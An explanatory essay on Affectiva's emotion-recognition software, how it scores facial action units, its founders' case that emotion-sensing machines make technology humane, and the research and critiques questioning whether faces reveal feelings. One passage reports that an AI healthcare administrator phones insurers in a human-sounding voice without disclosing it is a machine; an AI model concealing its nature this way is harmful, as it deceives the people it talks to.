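# Affectiva and the claim that emotion-reading machines make technology more humane

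## Affectiva and how its software reads a face

Affectiva is an American software company whose programs estimate what people feel from video of their faces. Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist from Egypt, founded it in 2009 as a spin-out of the MIT Media Lab. Its first customers were advertisers, and carmakers came later. Smart Eye, a Swedish supplier of driver-monitoring systems, bought the company in 2021. Affectiva calls its kind of product "Emotion AI" and says its mission is to humanize technology. The best-known statement of that mission is *This app knows how you feel* (el Kaliouby, 2015), an eleven-minute TED talk that includes a live demonstration of the software.

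### Picard's idea and the Cambridge system

Affectiva grew out of affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognise, respond to or simulate emotion. Picard named the field in 1995. She had been working on computer vision, and Picard (2010) recalls in *Affective Computing* that her colleagues could build filters that picked out edges and motion much as the visual cortex does, but nobody knew how to make a computer find what mattered to a particular person. When she turned to neuroscience, she kept finding emotion in work on attention, memory and even rational choice. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had studied patients whose frontal-lobe damage dulled their feelings, and who spent inordinate time on decisions that other people make easily. Picard came to think that machines would need some emotional intelligence to understand what people need.

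*Affective Computing*, the technical report in which Picard set out the idea, gives the example of a computer that teaches the piano. The program follows the pupil's playing and facial expressions. If the playing goes well and the pupil looks pleased, it sets harder exercises. If the pupil makes many mistakes and shows signs of frustration, it slows down and offers encouragement. Distress without mistakes is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a stuck key or a moving requiem. Picard sent a version of the report to a journal, which rejected it. One reviewer thought it better suited to an in-flight magazine. Picard published a book under the same title in 1997.

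According to PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?*, El Kaliouby found that book a year later while looking for a master's thesis topic in Cairo. She then built a system called MindReader during her doctorate at Cambridge. Most earlier programs dealt only with a few "basic" emotions, such as anger and joy. Her dissertation, *Mind-reading machines* (El Kaliouby, 2005), focused on six states of mind more likely to occur while using a computer: agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure.

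The examples came from a DVD that psychologists at Cambridge's Autism Research Centre had made to teach autistic people to recognise expressions. In *Real-Time Inference of Complex Mental States from Facial Expressions and Head Gestures*, El Kaliouby and Robinson used 174 of its clips, each five to eight seconds long, performed by thirty actors. The DVD included a clip only if eight of ten judges agreed that it could show the named emotion. MindReader tracked 25 points on the face. Every sixth of a second it registered small movements, such as a pull at the corner of the lips. Over about a second it combined these into gestures like a nod or a smile, and over two seconds it computed a probability for each of the six mental states. To see which gestures were informative, the researchers subtracted the share of time a gesture appeared outside a given state from the share of time it appeared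 in that state. The head shake had the largest difference, 0.42 for disagreeing, but no gesture was enough on its own.

*Mind-reading machines*, a set of lecture slides (Robinson, 2007), gives the accuracy as 77 percent. Random guessing among six states would score about 17 percent. The clips were all acted, and the accuracy figure leaves out ten on which the face tracker failed.

### From autism aids to a company

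Picard met el Kaliouby in 2004 and asked her to work in Boston. El Kaliouby said she was married and had to go back to Egypt. Picard suggested that she commute from Cairo, and el Kaliouby did so for three years.

They first built an aid for autistic people. In *An Exploratory Social-Emotional Prosthetic for Autism Spectrum Disorders*, el Kaliouby, Teeters and Picard described a wearable camera that would film whoever the wearer was talking to, analyse that person's face and head movements, and report the result during the conversation. The prototype in MIT Technology Review's *Help for Autism* (2006) had a small camera at the neck and a computer on the belt, and wearers could also turn the camera on themselves to learn how faces work. El Kaliouby told MIT News in 2014 that one version gave the wearer cues through a headset, such as "This person is bored". Picard contributed a sweatband that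 measured the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and starts to sweat.

The Media Lab's corporate sponsors saw both technologies on their visits. Firms in retail, banking and robotics were very interested in real-time data on how their audiences felt. In 2008 the two women asked the lab's director, Frank Moss, for a bigger research team. He refused and told them to start a company. According to PBS, they did so reluctantly. They soon replaced the wearable camera with a version of the software that ran on remote servers. Early on, the company also made Picard's skin sensors.

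### From pixels to an emotion score

Affectiva's software is based on the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system catalogues visible facial muscle movements as numbered "action units". Unit 12, for example, is the lip-corner pull of a smile, and unit 4 is the brow furrow. The system describes these movements without specifying what the person feels. A trained human coder can mark every unit in a video, but the work is extremely slow, so automating it is appealing.

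Two papers by Affectiva's engineers describe how its software, Affdex, reads a face: *AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016) and *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022). The sequence of steps is much the same in both, but the techniques used within the steps changed a good deal.

The program first finds the face and draws a box around it. It then locates landmarks on the face, which were 34 points in the 2016 version and four in 2022 (the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin). It uses these to work out which way the head is pointing, and it can straighten and resize the image so that every face is in roughly the same position for the next stage.

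The software then classifies action units. In 2016 it summarised the texture of the face as a pattern of light-dark edges, and a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of learned classifier, turned the pattern into a score from 0 to 100 for each movement. El Kaliouby had told her TED audience a year earlier that the software used deep learning, but the 2016 paper doesn't describe any. The 2022 version does use deep learning. Two convolutional neural networks, a type suited to images, take in the pixels and score twenty facial movements. To provide the training data, people in more than 90 countries let their webcams film them watching commercials. Trained coders marked the action units in about 55,000 of the videos, and 40,900 of those were used for training. The engineers then set each detector's sensitivity so that it would raise a false alarm 2 percent of the time.

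On 8,200 videos held back for testing, the detectors averaged 0.88 on a measure called the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a frame in which the coders marked a movement than to one in which they did not, so random guessing would get 0.5. The smile detector scored highest, at 0.97, and the dropped-jaw detector lowest, at 0.71. The average for people over 65 was 0.71, compared with at least 0.84 in every younger age group. The detectors were scored against the coders' opinions about which muscles moved, so these results don't show whether people felt the matching emotions.

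Emotions enter only after this, through arithmetic on the action units. Bishay and colleagues took the recipes from EMFACS, an offshoot of Ekman and Friesen's system that lists which units go with which emotion. They added negative weights for movements that point the other way. Anger comes out roughly as

anger = a × (brow furrow) + b × (lip corners down) + c × (lips pressed) − d × (brows raised) − e × (smile)

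where the letters are positive weights and a final step puts the total on a standard scale. Disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt each have a sum of their own. If all seven are absent, the software reports a neutral face.

Affectiva added sentimentality and confusion in 2022. EMFACS has no combination of facial movements for either, so the engineers derived their own. They compared the faces of people watching 15 sentimental commercials with those of people watching 15 others, and kept the twelve combinations that distinguished the two groups. They did the same with confusing and non-confusing commercials and found six. In both cases the label came from the commercial, so a viewer of a confusing commercial counted as an example of confusion.

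The software also produces two summary scores, valence and engagement. *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, which Affectiva wrote for the website of its sister company iMotions, defines both. Valence runs from −100 to 100 and represents how negative or positive the experience is. Smiling and raised cheeks increase it, while a furrowed brow, a wrinkled nose or downturned lips lower it. Engagement runs from 0 to 100 and is a weighted sum of eleven facial movements, including the smile and the brow furrow. It measures how much the face is moving, so either a scowl or a grin can raise it.

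### The demonstration and the data

The 2015 demonstration followed this sequence closely. A volunteer from the audience faced an iPad and made each expression on request. A white box appeared around her face, with points on her eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. El Kaliouby asked for a poker face and then a smile, and a green bar on the screen rose. A fainter smile also registered. The volunteer raised her eyebrows, which el Kaliouby called an indicator of surprise, and furrowed her brow, which she called an indicator of confusion. A few minutes earlier, el Kaliouby had described the same furrow as a strong indicator of a negative emotion. After showing these single action units, el Kaliouby moved to the combined scores. Joy went up when the volunteer looked happy. For disgust, el Kaliouby told her to think of the day Zayn left the pop group One Direction and to wrinkle her nose, and valence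 went well below zero.

El Kaliouby then said that Affectiva had collected 12 billion "emotion data points" from 2.9 million face videos in 75 countries, all from people who had agreed to take part, and that this was the largest emotion database in the world. She had explained during the demonstration that a data point is one score for one facial movement at one moment. The figures average about 4,100 data points per video. McDuff and colleagues report that the software scores fourteen movements ten times a second on a mobile device, and at that rate 4,100 data points would cover about thirty seconds of footage, the length of a television commercial. The 12 billion is therefore a count of the software's own output. Human coders had checked far less, tens of thousands of images according to the 2016 account.

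She also reported that, in the database, women in the United States were 40 percent more expressive than men, while in Britain there was no difference. She said people aged 50 and over were 25 percent more "emotive" than younger people.

### From advertisements to cars

By the time of the talk, Affectiva had been selling advertising tests for several years. The company recruited people to watch commercials in front of their own webcams, ran its software on the recordings, and gave the client a moment-by-moment chart of the combined reactions. A smirk when a product claim appeared might mean that viewers doubted it. El Kaliouby told MIT News that a brow that stayed furrowed to the end was "a red flag". Clients would then shorten the commercial or change when the brand appeared. In a study for Mars, about 1,500 people in the United States and Europe watched more than 200 advertisements, and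 Affectiva combined their reactions with a survey to predict sales. Chocolate drew the most engagement and food the least. Kellogg and Unilever were also clients by 2014.

Picard left in 2013, returned to health research and launched Empatica, which makes medical wearables, including a watch that monitors for seizures. In 2014 Affectiva released a kit that let outside developers build its software into their own products, under a licence that ruled out security and surveillance. One developer, Brain Power, used it for Google Glass games that help autistic children practise recognising expressions, which was close to the founders' original aim.

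Affectiva made cars its main focus in 2018. That March it launched Automotive AI, which monitors drivers and passengers through cabin cameras, and it was working on detecting drivers who were about to doze off. It had also begun to analyse voices. Affectiva raised $53 million from investors, including the advertising group WPP, before Smart Eye bought it in 2021. Korosec reported in *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M* that Smart Eye paid $73.5 million in cash and stock. Smart Eye already supplied driver monitoring to a dozen carmakers and wanted to add emotion detection to its eye tracking.

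### What carries the name in 2026

Affectiva now exists as a set of products inside the Smart Eye group. Smart Eye has built the car technology into its own systems. The advertising business went to iMotions, a Smart Eye subsidiary that makes software for behavioural research. iMotions (2025) announced that the developers' kit would continue as a separate product. Advertising remains a large part of the business. According to the company's website, its customers include 90 percent of the world's largest advertisers.

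The current kit, described in iMotions' *Affectiva SDK*, runs on Android phones as well as computers and can do all its processing on the user's device. It has new measures for pain and yawning. iMotions suggests using the pain measure to find "hard-to-watch" moments in films and the yawning measure to spot fatigue or boredom. iMotions says the database has 19 million faces from 90 countries.

Visitors to the CES technology fair in January 2026 could try a cut-down version of the software, recognisable from the TED talk. According to Smart Eye's leaflet *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025), the screen showed engagement, valence, joy and disgust, along with four movements of the brow and mouth. The full product covers more than twenty expressions and nine emotional states. The leaflet proposes using it in cars to tell whether a driver is angry or whether the passengers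 are enjoying the ride.

El Kaliouby herself has moved into investing, with the venture fund Blue Tulip Ventures, and hosts a podcast called *Pioneers of AI*.

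## The case that machines should read human emotion

El Kaliouby has argued for more than a decade that software like Affectiva's will do people good. Her argument is a chain of steps leading from the technology to the benefit. She laid out most of it in the 2015 talk and filled in the rest in later interviews.

### The argument in four steps

1. Emotion guides human life. It affects people's health, how they learn, the choices they make and how they get on with each other.
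2. Digital devices discard emotion. People show much of what they feel through the face and voice, and a text message carries almost none of it.
3. A machine that senses emotion can respond as a considerate friend or a good teacher would.
4. People who communicate through such machines will recover the signals that screens strip out, and will understand one another better.

The claim that emotion guides decisions has the firmest support. Damasio's patients with frontal-lobe damage are the usual example. El Kaliouby draws on her own experience to argue that emotion is lost online. As a doctoral student in Cambridge, she spent more hours with her laptop than with any person, while her husband was in Egypt. In *Software that detects how you feel*, a 2019 episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*, she described a late evening in the lab when she was homesick and in tears, and her husband couldn't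 see it. She says 93 percent of communication is nonverbal, so a text message carries only the other 7 percent.

Most of el Kaliouby's examples of considerate machines are everyday ones. She asked her TED audience to imagine a car that senses when the driver is tired, and a learning app that, much like Picard's piano teacher, slows down for a confused pupil and speeds up for a bored one. She also proposed a fridge that locks when its owner is stressed, to prevent binge eating, and the audience laughed. She later added that the car might take over the steering or signal the driver to pay attention, according to Hackford (2020), in *Reading Your Face*. Software could also watch for signs of stress or depression and alert a relative or doctor when someone departed from their normal pattern.

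In other examples, the machine helps one person understand what another is feeling. Glasses could help blind people read the faces around them and help autistic people interpret what they see. El Kaliouby also wondered what it would have been like to share her "real-time emotion stream" with her family while she was in Cambridge, as if they were all in the same room.

This case doesn't require software to read emotion perfectly. A tutoring program that detects half of a pupil's confusion is still better than one that detects none, as long as its false alarms do little harm. El Kaliouby also takes heavy use of screens as given, and told the TED audience that trying to curb it was "a losing battle". On that view, an emotion-aware video call should be compared with an ordinary video call rather than with a family dinner.

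The step from better machines to better human relationships is the hardest to support. El Kaliouby said on the podcast that people who can pick up each other's nonverbal signals face to face "end up being kinder people". The host, Caterina Fake, drew a comparison with road rage, where drivers forget that there is a person in the other car. But people may be kinder face to face because the other person is present and can respond. If so, emotion scores would convey the signals without making people kinder. The TED talk offers no evidence either way.

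### The emotion chip and the view from 2026

El Kaliouby thought that in about five years, around 2020, all devices would have an "emotion chip" and people would no longer remember a time when they couldn't just frown at a device and have it respond. In May 2020 she was promoting her memoir, *Girl Decoded*, and, as Hackford reports, still arguing that computers needed to learn to read emotional cues.

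The forecast was wrong. Weak demand, distrust, or uncertainty about what to do with the scores seems a more likely reason than a lack of suitable hardware, since the software already ran on any mobile device with a camera in 2015.

In a 2026 interview at MIT, published as Masters of Scale's *ChatGPT doesn't want you to email your ex*, El Kaliouby said that most AI is "completely oblivious" to nonverbal signals. It has no computer vision running in real time to detect that a user is stressed, hurried or sad, so it can respond only to what the user chooses to put into words. She still calls reading these signals the next frontier and expects AI to be able to do it eventually.

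She attributes the delay to companies building what they measure. In a conversation at the 2026 South by Southwest festival, published as Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, she said that standard AI tests concentrate on cognitive ability, and called for benchmarks of emotional intelligence. She gave the example of humanoid robots, which can fold laundry and unload a dishwasher. She said she wouldn't want one in her home because they are "big and scary" and lack the skills to interact with people. She also wants developers to test every new model against safety guidelines before release, because people in distress turn to chatbots and some have gone on to harm themselves.

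Her 2026 position is also that AI should augment people, not replace them. She applies this as an investor, though not strictly. One of her investments, SynthPop, makes an AI healthcare administrator that began with patient intake and is meant to take over more of the job over time. El Kaliouby accepts that a clinic using it may need fewer human administrators. The software also phones insurers for patients, in a voice modelled on the chief executive's that includes "umm". In *Is AI a Bubble… or a Massive Opportunity?*, Kirsner (2025) asked her whether the software discloses that it is a machine, and she said it doesn't.

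She has also changed her mind somewhat about how AI would bring people together. At MIT she said she wanted an assistant like the one in *The Devil Wears Prada* who whispers the names of approaching guests. It would use a camera to see who was there, but would learn much of what it knew from emails, calendars and messages. Her fund has backed two companies building parts of such an assistant.

Without looking at anyone's face, chatbots can now do some of what el Kaliouby hoped for. She told the MIT audience that she had drafted a letter to an ex-boyfriend and uploaded it to ChatGPT, expecting encouragement. Working only from the text, ChatGPT firmly told her not to send it and explained at length why, roughly as a considerate friend would.

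### Did detecting emotion help?

A program that responds to feelings first infers what the person feels, which is called affect detection, and then says or does something kind or useful. If people do better with such a program than with an ordinary one, either step could be the reason. To show that detection helped, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same kind words or extra help at moments unrelated to how they feel. Most of the experiments below lack such a group. They are also old, and today's detectors are better.

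Picard's group ran the earliest of them. Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, had 70 people play a new computer game for five minutes. For half of the players, the character kept freezing while the clock kept running. Everyone then filled in one of three on-screen questionnaires. One did not address their feelings, another let them vent, and the third asked how frustrated they were and displayed a sympathetic reply, including an apology for the "crummy experience". The players then had to play again for at least three minutes and could continue for up to twenty. The researchers had deliberately made the game boring so that players would have little reason to continue.

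People who had received sympathy played significantly longer than either of the other groups. Venting did no better than the questionnaire that ignored feelings. But the program asked people how frustrated they were rather than detecting it, and Klein and colleagues listed automatic recognition as a next step. It's also unclear that relief from frustration explains the result, because sympathy had the same effect on players whose game had run smoothly. And spending more time on a boring game is a questionable benefit. The researchers took it as a sign that people felt better about the computer, but it would also serve the game's maker. Klein and colleagues discuss possible misuse in the longer version of the paper, published in 2002.

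AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics through typed conversation, is similar to the tutor that slows down for a confused pupil. El Kaliouby and Picard both worked on a version that responds to emotion, and co-wrote *AutoTutor Detects and Responds to Learners Affective and Cognitive States* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008). This version checked the conversation and the learner's posture and face for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. If it detected confusion, an animated tutor would say that the material was difficult and encourage the learner to keep going.

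*A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2010) compared the two versions, and a later review, *I Feel Your Pain* (D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues), gives the results. The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to one tutor or the other for two half-hour sessions. Learners who knew little about the subject gained more from the emotional tutor, but only in the second session. Those who already knew a lot learned less from it in the first session. Arthur Graesser, one of the researchers, had told Education Week (2009) much the same about his earlier work: "You don't want a tutor to get emotional too quick". Students seemed to need some ordinary teaching first.

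The emotional tutor both detected feelings and offered encouragement, while the ordinary one did neither, so encouragement at random moments might have worked as well. An experiment with ITSPOKE, another program, which teaches physics by speech, tested that possibility directly. Forbes-Riley and Litman had it listen for uncertainty in the learner's voice and words. When a learner gave a correct answer but sounded unsure, the program added an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 72 learners to this version, one that never responded to uncertainty, or one that gave the extra explanations at random. Learners whose program responded to their uncertainty did slightly better than the rest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

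D'Mello and colleagues blame errors in the detector, which made the program miss many chances to help. A better detector might have produced a clearer result, and learners who received more of the well-timed explanations tended to learn more. Still, this experiment comes closest to isolating affect detection, and it showed no reliable benefit.

The same review describes a tutor that used an eye tracker to notice when learners looked away from the lesson. It then told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. Forty-eight learners used this version for some biology topics and an ordinary one for others, and they scored higher on deep-reasoning questions with the eye tracker. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained most and those with low aptitude did somewhat worse, so the pattern from AutoTutor did not hold in this study. The eye tracker measured attention, not feeling,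 and the extra repetition might have helped even without it.

El Kaliouby's tired driver is a similar case. A car can warn someone whose eyes are closing without detecting anything else about how they feel. That makes the example one of her most plausible, but it does little to support the idea that machines need to understand emotion.

### Glasses for autistic children

A randomised trial has also tested face-reading glasses, though with software from Stanford University rather than Affectiva. The product, Superpower Glass, runs on Google Glass. When a parent or therapist makes an expression, the child sees a matching emoji and hears a robotic voice name the emotion. The trial enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving a standard behavioural therapy. Forty of them also got the glasses, to use for 20 minutes four times a week over six weeks.

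Children with the glasses improved by an average of 4.6 points more than the others on a scale of social skills. But Furfaro (2019), in *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say*, reported that researchers were unimpressed. The scores came from parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses, and the comparison group did not get a sham pair. Nineteen children dropped out during treatment and another sixteen before the follow-up. Those who had the glasses used them for about half the recommended time. The gain had disappeared six weeks after treatment ended.

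The result is weak evidence that affect detection helped. Children with the glasses were also supposed to spend several sessions a week playing face to face with a parent, which might have helped by itself. If the glasses had worked by teaching children to recognise emotions, the children should have done better on the trial's two tests of emotion recognition, but there was no significant difference on either. The glasses may also help with a skill that most autistic children already have. El Kaliouby had told her TED audience that interpreting emotion was something autistic people "really struggle with", but Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Furfaro that most autistic children can already recognise emotions and have trouble instead with relating an emotion to its context and knowing what to do about it.

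### Perel's objection

Esther Perel, a couples therapist, thinks the approach could make people worse at dealing with one another. On the 2019 podcast she asked why anyone would use technology to understand the feelings behind a message when they could "walk five meters" and talk to a neighbour. Being with people is awkward and messy, she said, and people learn to handle the discomfort by going through it. The more they avoid it, the more uncomfortable it becomes, and the more they need technology to cope. If she is right, an emotion reader would be treating a problem that other devices helped create, while giving people another reason to avoid the practice they need.

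El Kaliouby agreed with much of this. People aren't practising eye contact or facing conflict, she said, so they aren't getting better at either. She then suggested another device, an app that could listen to a couple argue and tell one of them afterwards, "You were really yelling." Someone who heard that often enough might learn to notice it unaided, or might equally come to rely on the app. The autism trial gives a small reason to worry about such reliance, since whatever the children gained didn't last once they stopped using the glasses.

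Perel's objection is weaker when the other person is far away. El Kaliouby's husband was in another country, and a message that conveyed her tears would hardly have kept her from seeing him. The strength of the objection depends on whether people use a machine in place of human contact they could otherwise have had.

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, have made that question more urgent than it was in 2019. El Kaliouby is warier of them than she used to be. In 2015 she wanted devices to react as "an emotionally intelligent friend would", and in 2019 she said that the technology could be "your friend or companion" at home and help its owner sleep and eat better. In late 2025 she told Kirsner that the effect of AI on human relationships was by far her biggest concern. At MIT in 2026 she said she loved the idea of an AI "thought partner" but was very uncomfortable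 with a companion that replaces a real partner or friend. She does see some value in a patient listener for people who are lonely, or awake and worrying at two in the morning, if humans keep some oversight.

The MIT Media Lab, where Affectiva began, has since run a trial of chatbot use with OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these measures, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on them, whichever condition they were in.

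The trial gives neither side much support. The engaging voice didn't make people less lonely than plain text did, which is disappointing for anyone who expects warmer machines to bring people together. But the chatbot didn't read faces, so the trial doesn't test el Kaliouby's main proposal. Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes, which seems to support Perel, but the reason may simply be that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better or worse than going without.

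A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games. They found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, the more people wanted company, the more humanlike they tended to find the chatbot, and those who found it more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The measure did not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones.

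That is evidence against quick harm from light use, but three or four weeks is too short to test Perel's claim about people who avoid each other for much longer.

The larger trial doesn't much support El Kaliouby's distinction between a thought partner and a substitute friend either, since the effects of personal and non-personal conversations did not differ significantly. Her suggestion about limiting heavy use fits the results better. One of her fund's companies makes Tuffy, an AI manager that employees consult about problems at work. She told Kirsner that if someone spent more than four hours a day with it, perhaps it should send them to talk to their actual boss. Such a limit would make sense if heavy use makes people lonelier, which Fang and colleagues did not establish.

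## The objection that expressions do not show feelings

El Kaliouby's argument depends on people's faces and voices showing what they feel. Many psychologists doubt that faces do this reliably enough for a machine to act on. If they are right, a kind purpose is not enough to make the machine humane. A tutoring program that mistakes concentration for frustration will interrupt a pupil who was doing well, and a car that mistakes a squint into the sun for anger will try to soothe a calm driver. A person who kept making such mistakes would not seem empathetic, however much they cared.

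El Kaliouby's argument could still hold if the machines made occasional mistakes. But the critics say that the face often doesn't show what a person feels, so a better camera or more training data would not solve the problem.

### Three meanings of one score

A high joy score from Affectiva's software could mean that the face made certain movements, that observers would call it joyful, or that the person feels joy. Each of these claims has its own ground truth, the answer researchers score a detector against.

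Facial movements are the easiest to check. Trained coders can mark action units on video, or researchers can record the muscles' electrical activity with electrodes on the skin, a method called electromyography (EMG). Researchers find out how observers would label a face by showing it to people and asking them, but they usually have to ask the person being studied what he or she feels.

Self-reports are imperfect, because people can have an emotion without noticing it and some find it hard to put feelings into words. But there is no better measure. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) found no bodily or brain signal that reliably distinguishes one emotion from the others. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

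Some products only need to detect facial movement. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary set the doors of its Beijing office to open when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). An unhappy employee could open them with a fake smile. Affectiva's sellers promise more than detecting movement. iMotions defines facial expression analysis as measuring muscle movements "to quantify emotional expressions and affective states", which does not separate the claim to measure movements from the claims to measure expressions and feelings.

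*From seeing to showing*, a review of the neuroscience, reports that researchers have also studied how people perceive expressions much more than how feelings produce them. There is therefore more evidence about how observers label a face than about what the person feels.

### How often the face matches the feeling

The 2019 review is the critics' main evidence. The Association for Psychological Science asked five scientists from rival camps, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, to examine the research. They spent two years on more than 1,000 studies and, to Barrett's surprise, agreed. "They can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger," she said of the companies in an interview with The Verge, excerpted in the association's *Members in the Media*.

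In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, check what they feel, usually by asking, and record what their faces do. Barrett and colleagues drew on an analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols that pooled 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. The expected face appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11 to 35 percent depending on the emotion. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry.

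A scowl could still be good evidence of anger if people rarely scowled for other reasons. Most of the studies don't report how often a face appears without the associated emotion, which greatly affects how reliable the face is as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 15 of them. If they also scowl in 10 percent of the other 950 moments, because of bright light or a hard sum, there are 95 more scowls. A program that read every scowl as anger would be right 15 times out of 110, or about 14 percent of the time. If they scowled in only 1 percent of the other moments, it would be right about 61 percent of the time. Requiring more of the movements associated with anger should reduce false alarms, but the full set appears even less often than its parts.

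Smiles may also be a poor guide to feelings. El Kaliouby told Should This Exist? that a smile that also narrows the eyes, known as a Duchenne smile, is usually "a true spontaneous smile of enjoyment". Barrett and colleagues cite two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile, and all eight in the first were interacting with someone at the time. Engagement with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. If smiles are largely for other people, someone watching alone in front of a webcam, as in Affectiva's advertising tests, may show less than they feel.

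Actors want the audience to understand the emotions they portray, so their expressions should be easier to read. Barrett and other researchers tested this with photographs of professional actors performing detailed scenarios. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that, of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had a moderately consistent and distinctive face. To portray anger, for example, an actor might scowl, frown or even laugh, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*. Observers judged the emotion differently when they read the scenario as well as seeing the face.

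Barrett's favourite example of why context matters, which she uses again in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of a woman who might be in agony. The full photograph shows Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

### What defenders of expressions can say

Barrett and colleagues still say that facial movements carry meaning, and they found that people make the expected movements more often than chance for most of the emotions they examined. The dispute is over how much of that meaning is emotional, and whether anyone can identify the emotion without knowing the situation.

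Psychologists in Ekman's tradition hold that each basic emotion has a typical face. They explain much of the variation in expressions by what happens after the emotion starts. People suppress a scowl at work, for example, or follow local rules about when to show anger. This could be true, and it would reconcile the theory with the variation, but it helps the software much less because a camera can't detect a suppressed scowl.

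*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* takes a middle position. Fear, anger and joy have accompanying expressions, but envy, regret and jealousy seem to have no distinctive one. On this account, emotions have expressions when showing them to others tended to help our ancestors. A machine might therefore be able to detect some emotions, but the account doesn't obviously support Affectiva's scores for sentimentality and confusion.

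Barrett has remained unconvinced by the software since 2019. The November 2026 Northeastern Global News article reports her view that machine learning hasn't settled how to classify emotions and that sorting feelings into tidy categories loses something, and her main point is still the importance of context.

### Testing Affectiva against electrodes

Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht (2020) tested the company's product in *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG*. Twenty students imitated photographs of happy, angry and neutral faces for ten seconds each. They did this once in front of a webcam, for the software to analyse, and once with electrodes over the muscle that pulls up the lip corners and the muscle that lowers the brow.

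The researchers turned each method's output into a single number between −1 (angry) and +1 (happy). The electrode readings correlated at 0.76 with the software's smile and brow-furrow scores and at 0.79 with its joy and anger scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations are good evidence that the software detects movements but no evidence that it detects feelings, because, as Kulke and colleagues point out, nobody had to feel anything to do the task.

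The study was an easy test, even of detecting facial movements. Its correlations come from twenty people in three conditions, so they mostly show that both methods can tell a deliberate smile from a deliberate scowl. The software also responded much more strongly to the smiles. People imitating happy faces got an average joy score of 68 out of 100, while people imitating angry faces got an average anger score of 9.

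Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring facial mimicry*, made the test harder by showing 33 people videos of faces gradually becoming joyful or angry and telling them not to imitate what they saw. People tend to mirror such faces slightly anyway. When the face turned joyful, the electrodes picked up activity in the viewers' smile muscle after about 0.4 seconds, and the software registered a smile about 0.8 seconds later. When the face turned angry, the electrodes picked up activity in the viewers' brow muscle just as quickly, but the software registered nothing.

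Electrodes can detect contractions too small to see, so this is partly a limit of cameras in general. The limit still matters for el Kaliouby's plans, because a homesick student or a confused pupil is unlikely to make the kind of face that Kulke's volunteers made.

### "100% joy"

The podcast *Should This Exist?* tested Affectiva's iPhone app less formally in 2019. It ran the app on a 2017 BBC interview in which an expert on Korea was speaking live from his home when his two small children burst in. At one point he reached back and gently pushed his daughter away. Caterina Fake, the podcast's host, thought he might be grimacing. The app scored the moment as 100 percent joy, and Fake said this made her love the video even more.

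She had taken the score as information about the man's feelings. He may well have been amused, but he may also have been smiling because he was mortified and on television. El Kaliouby herself had said earlier in the episode that there is an "I'm embarrassed" smile. The app had probably detected the movement of his lip corners correctly. Observers might have disagreed about what to call the expression, as Fake's own first impression suggests, and only he could say how he felt.

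The "100%" makes the answer sound more complete than it is. Fake described the percentages as relative amounts of each emotion, while Kulke and colleagues treat them as probabilities. Under either reading, the number leaves out the chance that a perfectly detected smile isn't joy. A much older program gave similarly precise figures, with no way to check them, when it rated the Mona Lisa 83 percent happy, 9 percent disgusted, 6 percent fearful and 2 percent angry.

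### Polite smiles and Buolamwini's question

On the same podcast, Joy Buolamwini, an MIT Media Lab researcher who had exposed errors in commercial face analysis, raised the worry that such systems fail more often on some groups of people. Amazon's software, for example, had guessed that Oprah Winfrey was male. Buolamwini also questioned whether anyone can "measure an internal state from somebody's external expressions" at all.

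El Kaliouby's answer dealt with the group errors. She said that training data and design teams should be more diverse, and gave the example of clients in China who had complained in Affectiva's early years that the algorithm was "rubbish" on Chinese faces. The company found that many people there smiled very slightly out of politeness rather than happiness, and that the training data had no examples of this smile. Affectiva added some, which she said fixed the problem.

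Adding more examples was a sensible fix, but it doesn't answer Buolamwini's other question. Although software can learn from them that a slight smile in China is often labelled differently, they can't show whether a particular person smiling politely is also happy unless someone asks the people in the videos.

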